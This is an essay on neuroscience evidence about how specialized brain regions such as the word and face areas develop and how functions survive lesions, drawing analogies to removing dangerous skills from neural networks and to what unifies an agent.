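Reading is an especially clear case. Literate adults have a brain region that responds selectively to written words, but it cannot have evolved for reading. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Laurent Cohen point out that writing is too recent to have shaped the human genome, and that until the last century only a small fraction of people could read.

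Dehaene and Cohen explained this by *neuronal recycling*, in which a cultural skill takes over cortex that evolved for a related job. Reading needs cortex that can already recognize small, detailed shapes and has good connections to language regions. If only one region meets these conditions, reading should end up there in everyone. Writing systems should also have come to suit the visual system, since people would have struggled to learn ones that did not. Anderson cites evidence for this too. Characters in different scripts average about three strokes, and stroke junctions, such as T and Y shapes, occur with similar frequencies across scripts.

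The region, called the *visual word form area*, lies on the underside of the left hemisphere, just to the outer side of the face area. Good readers have it in about the same place whatever script they use. Cognition and Culture's *In praise of neuroscience (for once)* describes an epilepsy patient whose surgeons removed this tissue. The patient developed *pure alexia*, a loss of fluent reading in someone who can still speak and understand speech, and written words no longer produced their usual brain activity. The area was therefore necessary for that person's normal reading.

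### Whether reading displaces other functions

If reading takes over cortex that served another function, that function may suffer. Face recognition was the obvious candidate, since the face area is next to the word area. Dehaene, Pegado and colleagues, in *How Learning to Read Changes the Cortical Networks for Vision and Language* (2010), compared adults who could read with adults who could not. In the word area, better readers had stronger responses to writing and slightly weaker responses to faces. In the right hemisphere, their responses to faces were much stronger. Dehaene, Cohen and colleagues (2015) reviewed studies of illiterate people and concluded that learning to read shifts face responses toward the right hemisphere.

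This shift does not necessarily mean that anyone lost cortex used for faces. In the 2010 study, literacy made a difference only at points 8 to 12 millimeters from the center of the face area, not at the center itself. The study also compared different adults, so it cannot show how any one person's brain changed.

Dehaene-Lambertz and colleagues scanned ten French six-year-olds six or seven times each, beginning just before they started school. The children looked at words, numbers, tools, houses, faces and bodies while watching for the cartoon character Waldo. Before school, no part of their visual cortex responded most strongly to words, although it already had regions for faces, houses, bodies and tools. Within two to four months of starting school, a word area appeared at the usual adult location. It was clear in eight of the children and weaker in the other two.

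The researchers then checked how the same voxels had responded before the children could read. The voxels had responded modestly to tools and hardly at all to faces, and the response to tools persisted. The face, house, body and tool regions neither moved nor shrank, but as the children read faster, their right hemispheres responded more to faces.

These results led Dehaene-Lambertz and colleagues to revise the theory. In their revised version, reading takes over cortex that is not yet strongly specialized, which keeps the left face area from expanding into it later. In people who never learn to read, responses to faces and objects gradually take over that cortex instead. This would explain how illiterate adults can have stronger face responses at the site even though learning to read did not displace face responses in the children. The study included only ten children, but repeated scans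 of the same child are better evidence on this question than a comparison of adults who grew up differently.

A randomized trial also found little sign of a trade-off. In *Reading instruction causes changes in category-selective visual cortex*, Yeatman, McCloy and colleagues (2024) assigned 48 children aged about five to two weeks of lessons in either letters or spoken language, and recorded the magnetic fields produced by their brain activity before and after. The response to words compared with cars changed differently in the two groups, but mainly because the response to words fell in the spoken-language group, which no theory had predicted.

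Among the children who learned letters, those with a larger increase in their response to words also tended to have a larger increase in their response to faces, with a correlation of about 0.5, whereas a trade-off would produce a negative correlation. But general alertness could have raised both responses, and two weeks of lessons were not enough to create a word-selective response, so the trial cannot rule out competition over several years.

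Over longer periods, reading is more likely to take over cortex that prefers hands and arms than cortex that prefers faces. *Limb-selective regions in the lateral temporal lobe shrink from childhood to adulthood* (Cohnen, Kahler and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work by Marisa Nordt and colleagues, who followed children and adolescents between the ages of 5 and 17. Cortex that preferred limbs shrank with age, while the preference for words grew in the same area. *Individual variation in the functional lateralization of human ventral temporal cortex* (2025) adds that the voxels that came to prefer words had previously preferred limbs only weakly or had no preference. This agrees with the finding that reading takes over uncommitted cortex. The French study had no separate category for limbs, so it could have missed this change.

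Reading may not be the only reason limb regions shrink. Cohnen and colleagues compared 21 children aged 10 to 12 with 20 adults and found that limb regions on the side of the temporal lobe, outside the area that Nordt's team had studied, were also smaller in adults. Young children look at hands a lot, while literate adults look more at text, so limb regions might shrink partly because people pay less attention to hands as they grow up.

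Losing cortex to reading would matter most if it made people worse at something else. *The impact of learning to read on visual processing*, a 2015 editorial, describes a large study of children that found no effect of learning to read on general visual skills. The most likely loss is a narrow one, the visual system's initial tendency to treat mirror images as the same thing. This tendency helps people recognize a cup from either side, but readers have to tell b from d. Face recognition does not seem to suffer. According to *Longitudinal development of category representations in ventral temporal cortex* (2023), brain responses to faces became more distinct in both hemispheres over several years of school, even as responses to words became more distinct in the left hemisphere.

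### Modules that share their parts

The philosopher John Zerilli argued in 2020 that neural reuse is a serious problem for the kinds of modules that Fodor and Carruthers proposed.

1. Psychologists posit modules for whole abilities, such as language or understanding other minds.
2. If such a module is real, damage should be able to remove it while sparing the others.
3. Because of reuse, the units that damage can remove singly are parts that contribute to many abilities.
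4. So the brain's separable units have little in common with the modules that psychologists posit.

Premise 3 is too strong if it covers the whole brain. Some people with severe aphasia have almost normal nonverbal intelligence, so the language network seems to serve mostly one ability. Zerilli could answer that such cases are rare. Anderson notes that even patients famous for one specific deficit often turn out to have several.

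Reuse refutes *anatomical modularity*, the idea that each module has its own small, dedicated piece of brain. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, Anderson did not think it refutes every kind of modularity. Two processes could still deal with different subjects and use different information while running on much of the same circuitry.

But Anderson thought the sharing went much further than Carruthers supposed. Carruthers had compared the mind to a hi-fi system, whose owner can replace the speakers and keep the tape deck. Anderson saw the brain as more like a boom box, in which the radio and the tape player share knobs, transistors and chips. Changing a chip to improve the radio might also change how the tape player works. Carruthers wanted modules that share parts but can evolve separately, and the more parts they share, the harder it is for evolution to change one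 module without changing the others.

### Deleting a shared part

A developer who wanted to remove a dangerous skill from a neural network would face the same problem. Suppose a network can write malicious code, repair faulty code and prove theorems. All three skills use a part, S, that tracks how each step depends on earlier ones. The network scores 100 points on each skill, and S contributes 60 of those points for malicious code, 50 for repairs and 30 for theorems. The rest of each score comes from a part that only that skill uses, which for malicious code is called M.

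| Parts deleted | Malicious code | Repairs | Theorems |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| S | 40 | 50 | 70 |
| M | 60 | 100 | 100 |
| S and M | 0 | 50 | 70 |

S contributes more to malicious code than any other part, so a developer looking for the source of that skill would probably pick S. Deleting it leaves 40 points of the dangerous skill, halves the network's ability to repair code and lowers its theorem score by 30 points. If the developer tested only malicious code, the deletion would look like a partial success. Deleting M leaves the other skills intact but also leaves most of the dangerous one. Deleting both parts removes the dangerous skill and harms the other two as much as deleting S alone.

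If abilities differ in how shared parts work together, as Anderson proposes, the developer could instead delete M and cut only the connections through which S contributes to malicious code. This would bring the malicious code score to 0 and leave the others at 100, but only if S contributes to each skill through separate connections. Breaking into a program and repairing it both require finding its flaws, so those two skills may well use the same connections.

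## How learning produces specialized regions in the developing brain

The word area must come from learning, but it is harder to tell whether the face area does. Primates have lived among faces for millions of years, long enough for evolution to have produced a region for recognizing them. If the face area is also learned, the cortex would acquire its specialized regions much as a neural network acquires its parts through training.

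Researchers have defended three main views of how specialized regions develop. In the first, genes lay down *innate modules*, so a patch of cortex is meant for faces before the baby has seen any, and experience only tunes it. In the second, *interactive specialization*, proposed by the developmental psychologist Mark Johnson, regions begin with broad, overlapping responses and gradually become selective by cooperating and competing with one another as the child learns. In the third, *early wiring*, a region's connections are in place before it has a function, and they bias what it will learn.

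Regions of the developing brain can be compared to rooms in a new building. The plans may label one room "kitchen", the occupants may work out over time who does what in which room, or the kitchen may end up in whichever room has water pipes. The last two are compatible, since the location of the pipes could affect which room the occupants come to use as the kitchen.

### Monkeys raised without faces

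*Seeing faces is necessary for face-patch formation* (Arcaro, Schade and colleagues, 2017) describes three macaques raised by hand by staff who wore welders' masks. The monkeys saw faces only in test sessions, which took up at most two hours a week and showed mostly other pictures. The staff played with them several times a day and gave them toys and moving, fur-covered surrogates. The monkeys could also hear and smell others behind a curtain, and they later joined normal social groups without trouble, so general neglect is an unlikely explanation for what the scans showed.

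Four normally raised monkeys had stable patches along a groove in the temporal lobe that responded more to faces than to objects. In the three deprived monkeys, these responses were weak, inconsistent between scans or absent. The deprived monkeys still had regions for scenes and bodies in the usual places. Their hand regions were, if anything, larger than normal, with an average of 311 hand-selective voxels compared with 202 in the normally raised monkeys.

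Arcaro and colleagues use a map that monkeys have at birth to explain how experience could create these regions in the same places in every animal. On this map, neighboring points in the field of view correspond to neighboring points in visual cortex. Monkeys look straight at faces, so faces mostly activate the cortex that handles the center of gaze, and several of the face patches form there. Scenes fill the whole view, and scene regions form in cortex that handles the edges of the view. The map and the monkeys' looking habits could therefore determine where the regions form without any inborn preference for faces.

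The timing fits, because normal monkeys looked at faces more than at hands well before the age of 150 to 200 days, when face patches become detectable. The deprived monkeys looked more at hands, which suggests that monkeys learn to find faces interesting. Livingstone (2018), who worked on the study, supports Johnson's proposal that structures below the cortex first drive babies to look at faces and that the cortex takes over later, but she rejects the idea of an inborn template of a face. The looking tests cannot settle whether such a template exists, because the deprived monkeys first took them at 90 days, by which time an inborn tendency to look at faces could have faded.

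The same doubt applies to the face patches, since the monkeys may have been born with a face region that withered because they never used it. Arcaro and colleagues answer that nobody has found a face-selective region at birth. In very young monkeys, the relevant cortex responds more to faces than to scenes, but it responds equally to faces and objects. They add that an inborn region that appears only in animals that have seen faces would be almost impossible to distinguish from a learned one. According to *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology*, the monkeys' face regions never became as strong as normal, even after they began seeing faces. That could mean that the chance to form normal face regions had passed, or that the monkeys' later experience of faces still differed from normal.

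*Visual Experience is not Necessary for the Development of Face Selectivity* reports brain scans of people blind from birth as they touched 3D-printed faces and other objects. Part of their fusiform gyrus responded selectively to the faces. Because they had never seen a face, the habit of looking straight at faces cannot explain where their face region formed. They had touched faces, however, and had spent their lives among people, so the finding does not show that a face region needs no experience to develop.

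In *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained an artificial network to classify pictures after removing every image containing a face from its training data. Units selective for faces appeared anyway, though they were less specific to faces than those in a normally trained network. Some face selectivity may therefore be a by-product of learning to recognize other things.

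### Scanning babies

Researchers cannot deprive human babies of faces, but they can look for specialized regions at ever younger ages. Babies are hard to scan because they wriggle, lose interest and cannot follow instructions. *Organization of high-level visual cortex in human infants*, which used data from six infants, found no region that responded more to faces or scenes than to objects.

Kosakowski, Cohen and colleagues (2022), in *Selective responses to faces, scenes, and bodies in the ventral visual pathway*, suspected that the equipment was the problem. They recruited 87 infants, got usable data from 52, and based their main results on 26 infants aged two to nine months, who were scanned in a new head coil designed for babies. The infants watched short videos of faces, bodies, objects and scenes. In each infant with enough data, the researchers used a functional localizer to select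 the most responsive 5 percent of voxels in the places where adults have face, scene and body areas.

All three areas were selective. The face area responded more to faces than to each of the other categories. This selectivity did not appear in matched tests on 39 infants scanned with an older coil, so poor data probably explain the earlier failure to detect it.

Kosakowski and colleagues also checked whether the infants' brains were responding to simpler features that go with faces, such as curved outlines and a lack of fine detail. The videos with the most of these features showed objects and abstract swirls, and the face area responded less to both than to faces. The scene area was more puzzling because it responded about as strongly to the swirls as to scenes.

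These results rule out the idea that such regions take many years to appear. They are much weaker evidence on whether the regions are innate, because a five-month-old has already spent hundreds of hours looking at things, and a few months of learning may be enough to produce them. *The emergence of visual category representations in infants' brains* used scalp recordings of electrical activity and found face responses only after four months of age, although scalp electrodes could miss a small region that a scanner would find.

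Babies do not seem to need experience moving through places to develop a scene area. *The cortical scene processing network emerges in infancy*, by Kosakowski and colleagues, reports that scene-selective responses appear before infants can find their way around by themselves.

The largest study so far, *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex at 2 months* (O'Doherty, Dineen and colleagues, 2026), found visual categories in the brain at a younger age than earlier studies had. It analyzed scans of 101 two-month-olds and 44 nine-month-olds who saw pictures from 12 categories, such as cats, trees and shopping carts. The study deliberately left out faces and looked for patterns of activity instead of selective regions. If the brain distinguishes cats from trees, pictures of two different cats should produce more similar patterns than pictures of a cat and a tree.

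They did, even at two months and after the researchers controlled for color, size and shape. The division between animate and inanimate things was faint at that age, but its correlation with the brain patterns rose from 0.20 at two months to 0.55 at nine months and 0.66 in adults.

O'Doherty and colleagues then compared the infants' brain patterns with those in artificial networks, and a network trained on images matched them better than an untrained one. The features that the infants' brains used can therefore be learned from images. It is still unknown whether the infants had learned them in two months or were born with some of them.

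### Connections that come before function

Studying reading avoids this uncertainty because researchers can scan children before they have any experience of it. Saygin, Osher and Norton (2016), in *Connectivity precedes function in the development of the visual word form area*, scanned children at age five, before they could read, and again at age eight. They used a type of scan that traces the fiber bundles linking brain regions, which gave each small patch of cortex a "fingerprint" of its connections to the rest of the brain.

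Each child's pattern of brain connections at age five predicted where the word area would be three years later, but what the cortex responded to at age five did not. The connections may form even earlier. Li, Osher and colleagues (2020), in *Innate connectivity patterns drive the development of the visual word form area*, studied babies within a week of birth and found that activity at the future site of the word area was already more closely correlated with activity in language regions than activity in neighboring visual cortex was.

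These results support Dehaene and Cohen's view that reading develops in cortex that is well connected to language regions. Something similar could explain the face area in blind people, if it has early connections to regions that process information about other people. But connections that predict a region's later function don't necessarily cause it, since some unknown factor might shape both. Testing whether they do would require changing what a region is connected to.

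### Ferrets with rerouted vision

Mriganka Sur and his colleagues rerouted visual signals to the auditory cortex in ferrets, which are born with immature brains. Signals from the eyes and ears normally pass through separate relay stations in the thalamus, deep in the brain, on their way to the cortex. *Cortical GABAergic Interneurons in Cross-Modal Plasticity following Early Blindness* explains that the researchers destroyed one of the usual targets of fibers from the eyes in newborn ferrets and cut the fibers that carry sound signals to the auditory relay. Fibers from the eyes then grew into the auditory relay, which passed visual signals on to the auditory cortex.

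As the ferrets grew up, cells in their auditory cortex came to respond to lines at particular angles, as cells in visual cortex do. The researchers then trained rewired ferrets to respond differently to lights and sounds. After the researchers destroyed the normal visual relay, the animals relied mainly on the new route but still recognized lights as lights. They lost this ability when the researchers destroyed the rewired auditory cortex too.

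*Against cortical reorganisation* accepts the result but disputes a common interpretation of it. Noticing a light is a basic task, and a ferret can do it without using the cells that respond to angled lines. Auditory cortex may have kept detecting signals as it always does, but signals of a new kind. Sur's team itself suggested that auditory and visual cortex may process their inputs in similar ways.

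This objection counts against the claim that a patch of cortex can take up any job, but it counts equally against innate modules, at least for the early stages of sight and hearing. If the two areas do much the same thing with whatever input reaches them, most of the difference between them comes from their inputs.

### Sharp borders from smooth gradients

Most of the early biases researchers have found are gradual. For instance, the map of the visual field shifts smoothly from the center to the edges. But specialized regions can have fairly sharp borders. *Global modules robustly emerge from local interactions and smooth gradients* (Khona, Chandra and Fiete, 2025) shows mathematically how a smooth bias can produce a sharp border.

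The main example is *grid cells*, which help animals keep track of where they are. Each grid cell fires when the animal is at any of many places in a room, and those places form a regular triangular grid. Along one strip of cortex, the spacing of the grid grows in sudden steps, so the cells fall into a few modules, each with its own spacing. However, the other cell properties that researchers have measured change gradually along the strip.

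In the model, each neuron affects only its neighbors, in two ways. One influence has a reach that grows smoothly along the strip. The other reaches slightly further, and its reach is the same everywhere. With only the first, the network forms a repeating pattern of active and inactive cells whose spacing changes smoothly, without modules. Adding the second makes the strip break up into modules. At each position x, the pattern takes the spacing λ given by

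1/λ(x) = the value of k that maximizes F(k) + G(k, x)

Here k is the frequency of a possible pattern, meaning how tightly its bumps are packed. F(k) measures how strongly the fixed influence promotes a pattern of that frequency, and G(k, x) does the same for the graded influence. As x changes, F's many narrow peaks stay in place, while G's single broad peak shifts smoothly.

Suppose F has equally tall, narrow peaks at k = 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the center of G slides from 5 down to 2. The highest point of the sum will be close to whichever peak of F is nearest to the center of G. While the center moves from 4.4 to 3.6, the nearest peak is the one at 4, and the spacing does not change. Just below 3.5, the nearest peak becomes the one at 3, and the spacing jumps. Khona and colleagues use the term *peak selection* for this process, in which a smooth change produces abrupt jumps.

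Spacing is 1/k, so the spacings in this example are proportional to 1/5, 1/4, 1/3 and 1/2, and the spacings of neighboring modules should differ by ratios of 5/4, 4/3 and 3/2. The researchers compared these ratios with measurements from one animal.

| Spacings of neighboring modules | Measured ratio | Predicted ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 48.4 cm and 38.8 cm | 1.247 | 5/4 = 1.25 |
| 65.0 cm and 48.4 cm | 1.343 | 4/3 ≈ 1.333 |
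| 98.4 cm and 65.0 cm | 1.514 | 3/2 = 1.5 |

The researchers chose the best-fitting value for the model's one adjustable number, which shifts the whole series. Matching three ratios this closely with one number is still impressive, and they report good matches in other animals too. A stricter test would be to look for genes or cell properties that change abruptly at the borders. In MIT News' *How nature organizes itself, from brain cells to ecosystems*, Khona says the model predicts there might not be any.

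This model does not include learning from experience, and face areas may form in some other way. But it does show that genes need not specify each module separately.

The simulated modules also worked independently. When the researchers gave the whole strip a signal that the animal was moving, the pattern in each module shifted at its own rate, and the borders between modules stayed in place. Yet the connections across a border were as continuous as those within a module, so the borders would not be obvious from the wiring diagram alone.

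### The brain as a universal learner

Some writers on AI safety argue from the evidence for learning that the cortex is a universal learning machine. They contrast this with the evolutionary psychologists' view that the mind is full of evolved mechanisms. In their view, evolution supplied a learning method, a rough layout, a system of rewards and a few simple circuits, and nearly everything else in an adult mind comes from experience. They cite the rewired ferrets and blind people who navigate by echoes, which they process partly in cortex that normally serves vision.

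The dispute over how the mind gets its abilities bears on how people will build advanced AI. If the mind depends on many evolved mechanisms, engineers might have to design a counterpart for each. If it comes from general learning, simple algorithms with enough data and computing power could produce similar abilities, and people would control the result mainly by controlling the training. The success of large trained networks has since favored the second forecast about AI, but a method that works in machines may not be the one brains use.

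Supporters also cite the size of the genome, whose roughly 3 billion letters are far too few to list some 100 trillion connections between neurons. The genome therefore can't specify every connection, but it could still specify innate structure, because a few simple rules can produce a complex result. Peak selection, for example, needs only two local influences and a gradient to divide a whole strip of cortex into modules.

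A more serious problem for the theory is that the same specialized regions appear in nearly the same places in almost everyone. If any patch of cortex could learn any job, their locations should vary from person to person. Supporters reply that a region's location depends on its connections, so visual cortex is visual because it receives signals from the eyes. In newborns, the future word area is already connected to language regions, which supports this reply but also shows how much is in place before learning starts. The monkeys raised without seeing faces are also a problem for the theory, since a fully general learner should have been able to catch up once it saw them.

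The evidence best fits a general learning process working within evolved constraints such as early connections, maps and a sense of what is rewarding. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes a similar proposal by the AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes, who divides the brain into a part that learns and a mostly hardwired part that steers the learning.

On this account, one learning process can produce regions for faces, hands and words in the same sheet of cortex. Drexler's components, by contrast, have known functions before anyone connects them. But how a part arose does not determine whether it can be removed. The word area develops through learning, and a patient who lost it could no longer read fluently but could still speak. The simulated grid modules also arose without a plan for each one, but no boundaries in the wiring separate them.

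## What happens to a function when its brain region is lost

The patient whose surgeons removed the word area could no longer read fluently. Yet some people who lost the entire left half of the cortex in childhood can read. Neuroscientists often say that such a brain has *reorganized*, a term that covers at least four different events.

| Event | In the town | In the brain |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover | The butcher learns to bake | A region takes on a function it did not have |
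| Spare capacity | The bakery's small second branch bakes more | An undamaged part of the same network does more of the work |
| Unmasking | People notice that the grocer always stocked a few loaves | A region responds to a weak input that a stronger one used to hide |
| Workaround | People eat rice | The person performs the task by another strategy, such as recognizing friends by their voices |

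Only a takeover gives a region a new function. It is also the hardest to establish, because researchers have to rule out that the region was already contributing a little to that function before the loss.

### Language after early damage

In most adults, language depends mainly on the left hemisphere. In *Language and developmental plasticity after perinatal stroke* (2022), Newport, Seydell-Greenwald and colleagues studied 15 people aged 9 to 26 who had lost much of the usual language cortex to a stroke around birth, and compared them with 12 healthy siblings.

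In the scanner, participants heard sentences such as "A big gray animal is an elephant" and pressed a button if the sentence was correct. Compared with the same recordings played backward, the sentences activated mainly the left hemisphere in all 12 siblings and mainly the right in 14 of the 15 people with strokes. The exception had one of the two smallest areas of damage. The groups did not differ significantly on three of four language tests, even for sentences with one clause nested inside another. On the fourth test, which was very easy, the stroke group scored 98 percent and the siblings 99.7 percent.

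The right-hemisphere regions that now handled sentences normally help people hear emotion in a voice, and that ability survived too. The two functions overlapped less than they would have if the siblings' language activity had simply moved to the mirror-image position, so they seem to have come to use partly different areas within those regions.

Although their grammar was normal, many people in the stroke group had mild problems, such as slower processing and a slightly smaller short-term memory, even though Newport and colleagues had chosen people with few other medical complications. *School-age outcomes of children after perinatal brain injury*, which pooled earlier studies, found that children who had strokes around birth scored about 24 IQ points below other children at ages 7 to 13. About 61 percent of the children with strokes had weakness on one side of the body. The results varied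 a lot between studies.

Many of the 15 still had healthy tissue on the left that might have kept part of the language network, yet the whole network usually developed on the right. A woman known as EG shows the same pattern. She lacks most of her left temporal lobe, probably from birth, and her language network is in her right hemisphere. *Frontal language areas do not emerge in the absence of temporal language areas* (Tuckute, Paunov and colleagues, 2022) reports no response to language in her left frontal lobe in two sessions three years apart. That lobe contained the multiple-demand network, so the tissue was working. The researchers concluded that the frontal language areas develop only if the temporal ones exist. One case cannot establish this, but it suggests that losing a part early can change how the remaining parts develop.

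Even the loss of the whole left hemisphere can leave language intact. *The cerebellum specializes for language even in the absence of contralateral neocortical inputs* (Wang, Tuckute and colleagues, 2026) describes C1, a girl born without a left hemisphere who had no language or cognitive impairment at age 14. The researchers also examined the cerebellum, a structure below the back of the cortex. Each side of it connects mainly to the opposite half of the cortex, and language normally activates the right side more than the left. In both EG and C1, the balance had shifted toward the left side. But the right side still responded to language, even though C1 had no left cortex to send it signals. Some of the brain's layout for language may therefore not depend on the usual cortical input.

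In these cases, the right hemisphere seems to be using spare capacity more than taking over a new function. According to Martin, Seydell-Greenwald and colleagues (2022), in *A Weak Shadow of Early Life Language Processing*, the left hemisphere's advantage for language is weaker in childhood and grows until it can no longer be reversed. An infant's right hemisphere may therefore already be processing some language. Newport and colleagues note that in adults with aphasia, language shifts only modestly to the right hemisphere, and the shift cannot make up for what the left side did. Even after early damage, language does not always move to the right. According to *Structural networking of the developing brain*, children whose language stays in a damaged left hemisphere may have lasting trouble repeating speech.

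### Words and faces with one hemisphere

When drugs cannot control a child's epilepsy, surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect a whole hemisphere. Adults rely more on the left hemisphere for reading and more on the right for faces. If genes fixed this division, children who lost the left hemisphere would never learn to read, and those who lost the right would never learn to recognize faces.

In 2022, Michael Granovetter and his colleagues tested how well patients with only one hemisphere recognize words and faces. In *Overheard*, a Pitt Med interview about the study, the researchers say that patients scored about 80 percent on both, whichever hemisphere they had left. That is impressive for half a cortex, but below normal. *Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization* says that children also regain at least some movement and sensation after a hemisphere is disconnected.

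In *Functional Resilience of the Neural Visual Recognition System Post-Pediatric Occipitotemporal Resection* (2024), Granovetter, Maallo and colleagues later looked for the reason for the lower scores. They scanned nine people who had lost the visual recognition areas on one side in childhood, 12 patients who had had surgery elsewhere in the brain, and 21 healthy people. In the first group, the remaining side responded normally to faces, objects and words. Its response also fell when the same face kept appearing and stayed higher when the faces changed, which suggests that it could tell individual faces apart.

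The nine patients nevertheless recognized faces and objects less accurately than the other groups, though they did about as well with words. Granovetter and colleagues concluded that normal recognition needs both hemispheres. With only nine patients, they could have missed a small difference in brain activity. Still, a region can look normal in a scan even when the person performs worse than normal.

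It is unclear how much of the change in such patients followed the operation, because years of seizures may have shifted some functions toward the healthy side of the brain beforehand.

### Visual cortex in people born blind

The best candidate for a brain region taking over a different function is the visual cortex of people born blind. It never receives useful signals from the eyes, yet it becomes active when they read Braille or listen to speech. The neuroscientist Marina Bedny and her colleagues reported in 2011 that it takes part in processing language. *Neural representation of nouns and verbs in congenitally blind and sighted individuals* notes that its responses grow as the language becomes more complex, which a simple response to sound would not explain. In 2017 Bedny argued that, at birth, any area of human cortex can take on a wide range of unrelated mental functions.

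Stimulation provides some causal evidence. In one experiment, magnetic pulses over the back of the head doubled blind people's mistakes in reading Braille. In another, described in *Neural specialization for 'visual' concepts emerges in the absence of vision*, pulses there made blind people worse at coming up with verbs, and most of the mistakes concerned meaning. But pulses can spread to connected regions. The same paper found that activity in early visual cortex gave little information about which word a blind person had heard, and it treats the area's role in understanding words as an open question.

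Some of this activity may come from connections that sighted people also have. *Neuronal populations in the occipital cortex of the blind* found that early visual cortex in blind people follows the rhythm of speech, which is much simpler than working out what a sentence means. It may do this through existing pathways between the hearing and visual parts of the brain.

Other visual areas in blind people seem to process the same kind of information as in sighted people, but receive it through another sense. According to *Functional reorganization of the visual cortex in blindness*, an area that responds to visible motion in sighted people responds to moving sounds and touches in blind people. The face area's response to touched faces fits this pattern.

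### The argument that cortex does not reorganize

In *Against cortical reorganisation* (2023), Tamar Makin and John Krakauer argued that neuroscientists have misread nearly all the famous cases. They accept that people recover and that connections strengthen and weaken, but they deny that an area of cortex switches to a new function.

1. An area has reorganized only if it receives a new kind of input (or, in motor cortex, produces a new output), performs a new computation on it, and thereby guides behavior in a new way.
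2. None of the classic cases convincingly meets all three conditions.
3. Stronger use of connections and abilities that were already there can explain these cases.
4. So there is no good evidence that cortex reorganizes.

For premise 3, they cite an experiment on mice in which a stroke destroyed the patch of cortex for one whisker. Neighboring patches already contained some cells that responded to that whisker. When researchers plucked all the other whiskers, so that the mice had to rely on this one, those cells responded more strongly, but no additional cells began to respond to it.

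Some apparent takeovers may come from how researchers draw maps. They typically label each patch of cortex with the body part that activates it most. Suppose a patch responds to the index finger with a strength of 10, to the middle finger with 6 and to the thumb with 3. The patch is labeled "index". If an injection numbs the index finger, the label changes to "middle", although the response to the middle finger is still 6. When researchers numbed people's index fingers, the neighboring fingers seemed to take over the index finger's territory. The researchers then took the scans from before the injection, left the index finger out of the comparison, and got the same map.

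Even a real change in a cortical map may have little to do with recovery. In one experiment, monkeys practiced using their hands after a small stroke in the hand area of motor cortex, and the surrounding cortex that controlled the hand expanded as their skill returned. In another, monkeys recovered without training and became just as skillful, but the corresponding cortex shrank.

Two other monkeys lost the entire hand area and still recovered much of their hand use within about four months. At nine months, researchers switched off what remained of the primary motor cortex, but this did not bring back the impairment. It returned only when they disabled nearby *premotor* regions, which are involved in preparing movements and had helped control the hand all along.

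Makin and Krakauer apply the same reasoning to human cases. The right hemisphere responds to language even in healthy adults, so its role in language after an early stroke requires no new computation. In people born blind, pulses over visual cortex disrupted Braille reading more than pulses over the touch area for the reading hand. If visual cortex had merely taken over some touch processing, it should not matter more than the touch area itself. They also point to children who were born with cataracts and gained sight through surgery as late as age 12. These children could see some things immediately and were fooled by a visual illusion, which would be surprising if other functions had taken over their visual cortex.

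### Hand maps before and after amputation

The most famous case of apparent takeover involves amputation. In the brain's map of touch, the hand is next to the face. *Implications of CI therapy for visual deficit training* reports that in monkeys that had lost all feeling in one arm, touching the face activated 10 to 14 millimeters of the arm's part of the map. Most later studies in humans compared amputees with other people, so they could not show how any one person's map had changed.

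*Stable cortical body maps before and after arm amputation* (Schone, Maimon-Mor and colleagues, 2025) followed three adults who were about to lose an arm. The researchers scanned their brains twice before the amputation and for up to five years afterward, and also scanned 16 people who kept both arms. Participants moved their fingers, lips and toes during the scans. After the amputation, the three adults tried to move their missing fingers, which they could all still feel.

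A program learned to identify each finger from scans taken before the amputation. It was then tested on the last scans taken after the amputation, and it identified which missing finger the person was trying to move about 90 percent of the time for two participants and 67 percent for the third, whose control of the hand was poor even before surgery. All three results were well above chance. Lip activity did not spread into the hand area, and the maps resembled those of 26 people who had lost an arm an average of 23.5 years earlier.

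The study followed only three people, all adults, and some measures showed that the brain's representations of the fingers were slightly less distinct after the amputation. Schone and colleagues acknowledge that others have found remapping in children. But if the lips had taken over much of the hand's brain region, repeated scans of the same person should have shown it.

### Evidence on the other side

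Other findings suggest that adult brains can change more. In *Hand-to-Face Remapping But No Differences in Temporal Discrimination*, 42.1 percent of arm amputees felt a touch on the face as a touch on the missing hand. Makin and Krakauer answer that an experimenter's questions can prompt such feelings. In better-controlled tests, amputees reported these feelings no more often than people with two hands did.

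*Cortical Plasticity After Surgical Tendon Transfer in Tetraplegics* reports evidence that is harder to dismiss as suggestion. Surgeons moved the tendon of an elbow muscle so that paralyzed patients could use it to grip. Over the following months, the brain activity that controlled the muscle moved toward the hand area. The study had only a few patients, and the shift could reflect stronger use of existing connections from the hand area. *Beyond motor recovery*, a review of facial paralysis, reports that larger changes in motor cortex are associated with worse symptoms, and rejects the idea that these changes are mere by-products. However, the evidence is correlational, and worse nerve damage could cause both.

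Makin and Krakauer's argument also depends partly on their definition of reorganization. If a region succeeds at a job, they can usually say that it must have had the capacity already. The definition is not empty, because the ferrets with rerouted vision met two of its conditions, but it excludes changes that matter a great deal to the person. Newport and colleagues say their own results show a dramatic capacity for early reorganization, though they agree that only certain areas can take on language. The two sides disagree more about what to call the change in the right hemisphere than about whether that hemisphere can support normal sentence processing.

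### Removing a part from a system that learns

On either account, a function can survive the loss of the region that normally performs it, especially when the damage comes early. The single-function losses that the hopeful argument relies on are most likely to last in adults. If a newborn loses the left language regions, language may develop in the right hemisphere instead.

Deleting a dangerous skill from a neural network may not remove it permanently either. Tests just after the deletion might show that the skill is gone, but with further training, a weaker route to the same result could grow stronger, as the premotor route apparently did in the monkeys, or the network could find a workaround. Stopping further training would prevent relearning, but not the immediate use of an existing backup. Some artificial networks do compensate for or relearn abilities that researchers have ablated.

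## What makes a system of specialized parts one agent

People who lose a brain region, or even half the cortex in childhood, can usually still make plans and act on them as one agent. Something must hold the remaining parts together, and a list of each part's strengths would not explain what that is.

Being a unified agent involves four conditions, and a system can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree.

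- **Selection:** one process settles what the whole system does next.
- **Access:** that process can use information from all the parts.
- **Shared values:** the same standards train or judge all the parts.
- **Persistence:** plans last long enough to guide later actions.

Split-brain patients are a hard case for these conditions. Surgeons cut their *corpus callosum*, the bundle of fibers that connects the two halves of the cortex, to control their epilepsy. The table compares such a patient with a healthy person, a company, and a set of AI services that different clients run separately. The scores are rough judgments.

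| Condition | Healthy person | Split-brain patient | Company | Separate AI services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | High | Disputed | Medium: executives make the largest decisions, staff make most others | Low: each client decides what to request |
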